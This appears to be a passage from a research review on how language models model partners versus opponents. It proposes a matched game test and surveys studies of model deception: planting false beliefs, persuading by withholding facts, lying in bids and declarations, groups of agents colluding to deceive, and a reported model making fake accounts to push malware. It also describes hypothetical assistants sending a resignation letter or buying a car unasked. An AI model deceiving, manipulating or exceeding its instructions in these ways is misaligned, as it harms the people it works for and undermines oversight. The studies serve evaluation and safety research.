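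Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, extended the method using GPT-4o. After each round, their agent also works out what it could have earned and revises its strategy. They compared it with the original method and with plain GPT-4o, running each game five times:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, plain GPT-4o did about as well as the full system, and each did best against three of the six opponents.
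- In the Battle of the Sexes, plain GPT-4o often failed to coordinate. Adding hypotheses helped, and the full system did best.
- In rock-paper-scissors, hypotheses alone were enough against opponents who repeated one move. Against opponents who changed their moves, the full system did better.

Modeling the other player can lower an agent's payoff if the agent looks only one round ahead. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 6 points per round, mutual defection earns 2, and defecting against a cooperator earns 10. If an agent correctly predicts that tit-for-tat will cooperate in the first round, it can earn 10 points by defecting. But if it keeps choosing the reply with the highest immediate payoff, it earns only 2 points in every later round. The original method got stuck here because it ignored how the other player would react, and accurately predicting the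 next move does not prevent that mistake.

The two studies therefore don't link the benefit of modeling to competition. Both systems already score their predictions of the other player's moves, so comparing prediction accuracy across the games would be a more direct test than comparing rewards.

### A matched test

Hide and seek can be turned into a fair test with a small change. Xie and colleagues' version is competitive in both roles, because the other player's goal switches between matching and mismatching along with the model's. To vary the incentive, researchers have to hold the other player's goal fixed and change only the model's:

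| | Other player gains from matching | Other player gains from mismatching |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gains from matching** | Common payoff | Zero-sum |
| **Model gains from mismatching** | Zero-sum | Common payoff |

The full test needs all four cells because some models handle matching and mismatching differently. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was much worse at acting on its own predictions as seeker than as hider. A researcher who used only the left-hand column could mistake this difference for an effect of competition, but averaging over both columns removes it.

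The test would work like this:

1. A program plays a series of matches with the goal of matching the other player's choices. Before each choice, the researchers record its exact probability of going right. They repeat this with a program whose goal is to mismatch.
2. The program's opponent in these recordings follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the program. Xie and colleagues used a rule of this kind, in which the player's tendency to go right rises and falls in a wave.
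3. The model sees each history twice, in separate conversations. In one it gains from matching the program's next choice, and in the other from mismatching it.
4. The researchers score the model's forecast, its choice and its expected payoff separately.

The program should track only the player's past choices, as ToM0 does. A more sophisticated program would reason about what the player wants. Its next move could then depend on whether the player was a partner or an opponent, so the same history would no longer be correct for both.

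Suppose the program will go right with probability 0.8. A model that gains from matching should go right, and one that gains from mismatching should go left. If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.6 points. The difficulty, the information and the reward for a correct forecast are the same in both settings. If the model forecasts 0.7 when the program is a partner and 0.8 when it is an opponent, its squared error falls from 0.01 to zero, but the more accurate forecast doesn't lead to a better choice or a higher expected payoff.

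If the forecasts were equally good but the model chose the right reply more often when competing, the difference would be in functional theory of mind, not in prediction. Researchers should collect some choices without asking for a forecast, since asking can change how a model plays.

The history should leave out past payoffs. A run of matches would be a success for a player who wanted to match and a failure for one who didn't, and a model might think harder after losing. The model could still work out the payoffs from the choices, so the researchers should also select histories in which the players matched about half the time.

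The incentive could also bias a forecast without making it more accurate. Li and colleagues found such a bias in negotiations, where a model's own preferences affected its guesses about the other side much more than the tone of the messages or the other side's status did. In the matched test, a model rewarded for matching might predict that the other player will go where it plans to go itself. Researchers could detect this by checking whether its forecasts lean toward the rewarded outcome. A third condition, in which the model only observes, with no reward at stake, would show whether competition improves the forecasts or cooperation makes them worse.

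### How many matches are enough

Suppose researchers assign separate matches to the competitive and cooperative conditions and want to detect a difference of 0.02 in forecast error. Assume that the error varies between matches with a standard deviation of 0.06. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, they need

matches per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 / 0.02)² ≈ 141

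The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Most of Xie and colleagues' live comparisons used 20 matches per condition. With that number, the difference would have to be about 0.053 to have the same chance of detection. Adding matches helps more than asking for more forecasts within each match, because forecasts based on the same history tend to share errors.

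Showing the same histories in both conditions should reduce the number considerably, because a history that is hard to predict is then hard in both. What matters is how much the difference between the two errors varies from match to match. When Xie and colleagues compared two ways of asking GPT-5.4 for a forecast on the same 24 matches, their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 for that difference. With this value, the test needs

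matches = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 / 0.02)² ≈ 18

Changing the incentive could affect forecasts less evenly than changing the question, so a pilot study should check this value first. Smaller effects also need more data, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes four times as many matches.

A result that isn't statistically significant wouldn't show that the incentive makes no difference. To support that conclusion, the confidence interval would have to exclude any difference large enough to matter, such as 0.02 in either direction.

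### Live play, unfamiliar players and neutral wording

Recorded histories can't show what a model does to learn about the other player. A model might try an unusual move to see how a rival reacts, or make itself predictable to help a partner. The researchers should therefore also run live matches with the same four combinations of goals, and some of the other players should be programs that reason about the model's beliefs.

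Live matches bring back the problem of unequal difficulty, because partners try to become predictable and opponents don't. Evaluators should therefore compare a model's forecast error with that of a predictor trained on other matches of the same kind. If the model's error is 0.03 above the predictor's with partners and 0.01 above it with opponents, the model makes better use of the available information when competing, even if its raw error is higher against opponents.

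Some of the other players should also be unlike the model being tested. Copies of one model can coordinate through shared habits, although Lupu and colleagues found no general advantage for copies over mixed pairs of language models in Decrypto. The kind of partner still mattered in their study. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did best with other language models, but it understood people's hints less well than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did. Testing with programs, models from other developers and people would give a better picture than testing with only one of these groups. Jiang and Wang propose a negotiation experiment that shows how to score forecasts of a real person's reply.

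The basic version of the test should use neutral wording. The prompt can say "the other player" instead of "partner" or "opponent", label the choices with random letters, and state the payoffs without telling the model to win or to help. Researchers can then add "partner" and "opponent" in separate versions, sometimes in conflict with the payoffs. If "opponent" improves forecasts even when both players gain from matching choices, the improvement comes from the wording rather than the incentive. Researchers should also vary the prompt's language and the order in which it names the players.

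### What this means for safety testing

Safety evaluators often want to know the most a model can do, which a test can underestimate if it doesn't draw out the ability. DeepSeek-R1's two very different scores in two-player Hanabi show how much a result can depend on the test. If competition draws out better modeling of other agents, evaluators who test a model only as a helpful partner will underestimate how well it can infer what people believe. Testing only with rivals will cause the same problem if cooperation draws out better modeling. The evidence so far doesn't settle which is more likely, so evaluators should test models in both settings.

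Suppose a model predicts a partner's actions no better than a constant guess would, but clearly beats that baseline when it predicts an opponent's. An evaluator who ran only the cooperative test might conclude that the model can't predict other agents well. The better result is the relevant one for claims about what the model can't do. To claim that the model will reliably understand its users, the evaluator should use the cooperative result, because cooperation is closer to how people will use it.

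Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into eliciting opponent modeling. Lupu and colleagues distinguish generalist agents, which play without training or prompts designed for the game, from specialist agents, which may use both. Generalist results describe a model's ordinary behavior, but evaluators who want an upper limit on its ability also need to test specialist agents. They need to put equal effort into the competitive and cooperative conditions, because a better prompt in one could be mistaken for an effect of the incentive.

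Scoring forecasts and choices separately also helps here. A model that forecasts well but chooses badly already has useful information about the other player, and a prompt that emphasizes the payoff may be enough to make the model use it. Poor forecasts are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the test may have failed to draw it out. Before concluding that the model lacks the ability, an evaluator should at least try different prompts, more time to reason and some training on similar games.

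## What an asymmetry would mean for deception

If competition draws out better modeling of other agents, it could also make models better at deceiving them. The argument has three steps:

1. Models track another agent's beliefs better when that agent is an opponent.
2. Deception works by causing false beliefs, so a model that tracks beliefs better can deceive better.
3. Models will therefore deceive most capably where they have the most reason to.

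The evidence for the first step is mixed, but the other two can be tested without settling it.

### What a lie requires

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a view from developmental psychology that supports the second step. On this view, deceiving someone on purpose involves planning for them to hold a false belief, which requires understanding that others can hold false beliefs.

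But a false signal can also work without such understanding. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) bases its definition of deception on research with animals. Some birds feign injury and anglerfish waggle a lure, without needing any idea of what the other animal believes. A language model could similarly learn to call a product "top quality" because that sells it, without estimating what any buyer thinks.

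Opponent modeling matters more when a lie has to fit what its target knows. If Ann tells Ben the key is in the drawer when he has just looked there, the lie fails. Even then, theory of mind isn't enough for strategic deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists two other requirements: the model must understand its situation, including whether someone is testing it, and must choose actions for their expected consequences.

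The same skill also has honest uses. Street points out that a model could tailor an explanation to what a learner already understands. A listener can also catch a lie by asking what the speaker would gain from being believed, and *AVCORP* (2026) applies theory of mind to identifying and resisting deception. Better opponent modeling could therefore help both deceivers and the people or models trying to catch them. The win-based ratings from Among Us can't show which side would gain more.

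### Planting true and false beliefs

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) directly tested the ability to change beliefs and found that six models, like people, instilled true beliefs more easily than false ones. Each model controlled a simulated place such as a hotel, where it could move people and objects between rooms. Its goal might be to make Olivia believe that the kettle is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. One solution is to let her see the kettle in the kitchen, send her out and then move it to the lobby.

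The test had 120 goals in each of five settings, and some goals involved second-order beliefs. Slater and colleagues also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, in which the model read a story and said who believed what. These are the success rates on the 440 tasks that included a false belief:

| Model | Answering questions about the beliefs | Causing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
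| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering the questions but succeeded less than half as often as GPT-5 when it had to act. A model that can describe someone's beliefs may therefore still be bad at manipulating them, although GPT-5 was about equally good at both. People scored between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

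Slater and colleagues consider it a good sign for safety that false beliefs were harder to cause than true ones. However, this gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models, so the protection may shrink as models improve.

The characters in this test went wherever the model sent them and had no goals of their own, so they were neither partners nor opponents. The models also had nothing to gain from what anyone believed, so the results don't show when a model would choose to deceive. A useful comparison would have the model plant the same false belief in a friend, who will enjoy the surprise party it hides, and in a rival, who will lose money. If the model did better with the rival, the difference couldn't come from false beliefs being harder to cause than true ones.

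### Persuading by leaving things out

People can also mislead without saying anything false. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows all the facts and can't misstate them, but can choose which to reveal.

Suppose the proposals concern AI policy, and the target wants more safety, faster development and more public trust. It gives a proposal one point for each increase it knows about and subtracts one for each decrease. The persuader wants it to choose A:

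| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (it keeps its first choice in a tie) |
| Also, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing two facts and hiding the other two. An honest adviser who wanted the target to get its best option could reveal everything, without working out what the target knows or wants. Misleading the target therefore takes more modeling than informing it.

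The persuader either sees what the target knows and values or has to find out by asking. When OpenAI's o1-preview could see this information, it won 78 percent of games against a program that always chose rationally. When it had to ask, it did not do significantly better than a 10 percent benchmark for chance, while people won 29 percent.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with the newer o3 and then replaced the program with people. In one version, the human targets played someone with assigned values, and in the other they used their own:

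| Target | People, informed | People, uninformed | o3, informed | o3, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 22% | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| People with assigned values | 35% | 34% | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own values | 54% | 37% | 94% | 43% |

Without information about the target, o3 almost always failed against the rational program but persuaded people about as often as human persuaders did. It learned little about the people first, asking those with assigned values an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. The facts it revealed would have persuaded the program in 2 percent of those games.

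Moore and colleagues suggest that people were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they cared about. People may also have accepted the option the persuader preferred when it was no worse for them. Judged by the values they were assigned, they almost never chose worse than the program would have, so o3's success in that version doesn't show that it tricked them into bad choices. The samples with human targets were also small, at 18 to 62 games per condition.

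These results weaken the second step of the argument. A model can influence people without modeling them well, so a low score on opponent modeling doesn't show that it would be bad at misleading them.

### Ability and tendency

The third step concerns ability, but the harm from deception also depends on how often a model tries it. Suppose a model lies in half of its negotiations and the other side believes 40 percent of those lies, so the model misleads the other side in 20 percent of negotiations. If better opponent modeling raised the share of lies believed to 60 percent but the model lied in only a fifth of its negotiations, it would mislead the other side in 12 percent of them.

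Training can change how often a model lies separately from how often its lies succeed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on dialogues graded for deception raised the success rate of its lies from 41 percent to about 76 percent. The rise was almost the same whether the training aimed at honesty or at business success. A different kind of honesty training, which rewarded outcomes, lowered the model's rate of lying from 51 to 40 percent.

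We can learn little about a model's tendency to deceive from games such as Werewolf and Diplomacy, because lying is part of playing them well. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when the prompt supplies a deceptive goal, success shows that the model can pursue that goal, but not that the goal came from the model.

Permission to lie can also increase lying without making it more effective. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid for contracts while a GPT-4o auditor compared their claims with private descriptions of their actual abilities. At least one falsehood appeared in 84 to 94 percent of single-bid sessions without permission to deceive and in 90 to 98 percent with it, but permission changed no model's win rate by more than 4 percentage points. When pairs of models could question each other over several turns, permission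 never raised the reported win rate.

The bidders improved with practice. After Qwen3-Max reflected on one session and revised its strategy, its win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent in the condition that allowed deception, and it made more false claims. Every condition was competitive, so the experiment didn't measure how often the same models would exaggerate to a partner.

More reasons to deceive don't always produce more deception. *DecepEval* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive to deceive in tasks that used software tools, and the model deceived 58.7 percent of the time. When the researchers added pressure, a conflict and an opportunity, deception fell to 19.3 percent and open refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. The model often gave safety warnings, so it may have found the tasks with all four conditions more suspicious. The experiment covered only one model and added the conditions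 in only one order.

### Lying to partners and rivals

Taylor and Bergen come closest to a matched test of whether competition makes models lie more. They had 18 models choose between two options and then send a message to another player who had not yet chosen. The basic prompt did not mention lying. The researchers ran 144 trials per condition and counted how often a model misreported its choice.

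The study compared three games with different payoffs. One was competitive, much like hide and seek. In the cooperative game, both players did best if both chose A, while B guaranteed a smaller payoff. In the third game, every payoff was zero. Eleven models misreported their choice more often in the competitive game than in the zero-payoff game, but only four misreported it more often in the competitive game than in the cooperative one. The paper's discussion section gives this last count as one.

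When models misreported their choice in the cooperative game, they most often reported A after choosing B. B gave them the same payoff whatever the other player did, so the false message gained them nothing, while a partner who believed it would get zero. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models chose B to protect themselves but named the option that was best for both players.

Eleven models also lied more when their message could still affect the other player's choice than when the other player had already chosen. They seem to have been sensitive to whether a lie could work, although this requires only noticing the order of events. These are older models, such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, so newer ones may behave differently.

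Working with other agents can also increase deception. *When Agents Collude* (2026) compared single agents with groups under the same prompts. When prompted to act ethically, single agents deceived and kept it up under questioning in 7 percent of cases, and groups did so in 37 percent. When prompted to be ruthless, single agents did so in 60 percent of cases and groups in 83 percent. An evaluator who looked for deception only between rivals could miss agents cooperating to deceive someone else.

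### Declarations and attacks in a sustainability game

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied lying over longer games. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini managed industry and military forces while sharing a limited natural resource. Each agent had about five neighbors on average and could attack them. Before each turn, it told its neighbors whom it planned to attack, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents did next.

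Agents' declarations turned out to be false 44 percent of the time without permission to lie and 65 percent of the time with it. Most false declarations were bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Permission raised the share of diversions from 17 to 34 percent. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 percent of declarations.

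As with broken promises in Diplomacy, these rates probably overstate deliberate lying, because they include changes of plan. If an agent with five neighbors chose a new target at random each turn, four out of five of its attacks would look like diversions even if it never meant to mislead anyone.

The low rate of broken peace promises is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all declarations, and agents may rarely have promised peace. The study had no cooperative version, so it can't show that competition caused any of the false declarations.

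*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute on a model that, outside a game setting, made fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer.

### Training models to win an audience

Training a model to compete could also change how likely it is to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 audience members who chose between the two, and the model then trained on the winning message. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

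GPT-4o checked the results for false or misleading claims. The table shows the percentage of messages with misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two:

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained to predict audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
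| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The rates rose in five of the six rows, even though the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The absolute changes were small. The largest increase El and Zou report, 188.6 percent more disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent.

Winning and misleading didn't always go together. After training, Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's less than one percentage point more often than chance, yet misrepresentation still rose. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons, but that doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

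The second training method rewards a model for predicting its audience, so its results give some evidence about whether better audience modeling leads to more deception. If it does, the values in the last column should be consistently higher than those in the column before it. They are higher in three rows, lower in two and the same in one. This evidence is only indirect, because the extra training may not have made the models much better at predicting the audience.

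Many of the false claims also don't require a model of the audience. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. It could have learned that specific details win without learning to predict what a buyer would believe.

El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained toward a cooperative goal. A useful comparison would be a copy trained on the messages that left the audience with the most accurate beliefs about the product. If that copy also made more false claims, competition wouldn't be the explanation.

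### Harm without intent

A model that understands partners poorly can cause harm without deceiving anyone. Street describes a user who complains about their boss to an assistant that can send emails. The user wants help asking about a new project, but the assistant infers that they want to quit and sends a resignation letter. In another example, a user who wants to start saving for an expensive car mentions wanting one, and the assistant takes this as an instruction to buy it.

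The errors that models make in games could easily lead to such mistakes. In Decrypto, models treated the listener as having the same information they had, and in negotiations, their own preferences influenced their estimates of what the other side wanted. In MindGames, o3 rarely asked people what they wanted. It could still persuade them without asking, but an assistant that acts without asking will sometimes do the wrong thing.

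Misunderstanding is probably a more common risk than deception in ordinary use, because almost every request requires the model to infer what the user wants, while few give it a reason to deceive. Misunderstanding is also easier to fix. An assistant can ask for confirmation before it sends an email or spends money, and the user can correct it. Confirmation protects less against deception because a deceptive model could misdescribe what it is about to do. A successful deception may also go unnoticed for longer, so it could do more damage even if it is rarer.

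If models understand opponents better than partners, developers will have to deal with both deception and misunderstandings. Making models worse at tracking beliefs might make some lies less effective, but it would also lead to more misunderstandings. o3's results suggest that it wouldn't stop models from persuading people either. Training models to understand partners better would reduce misunderstandings, but the skill might also help them deceive. After such training, developers should therefore check how often a model lies and how often its lies succeed.
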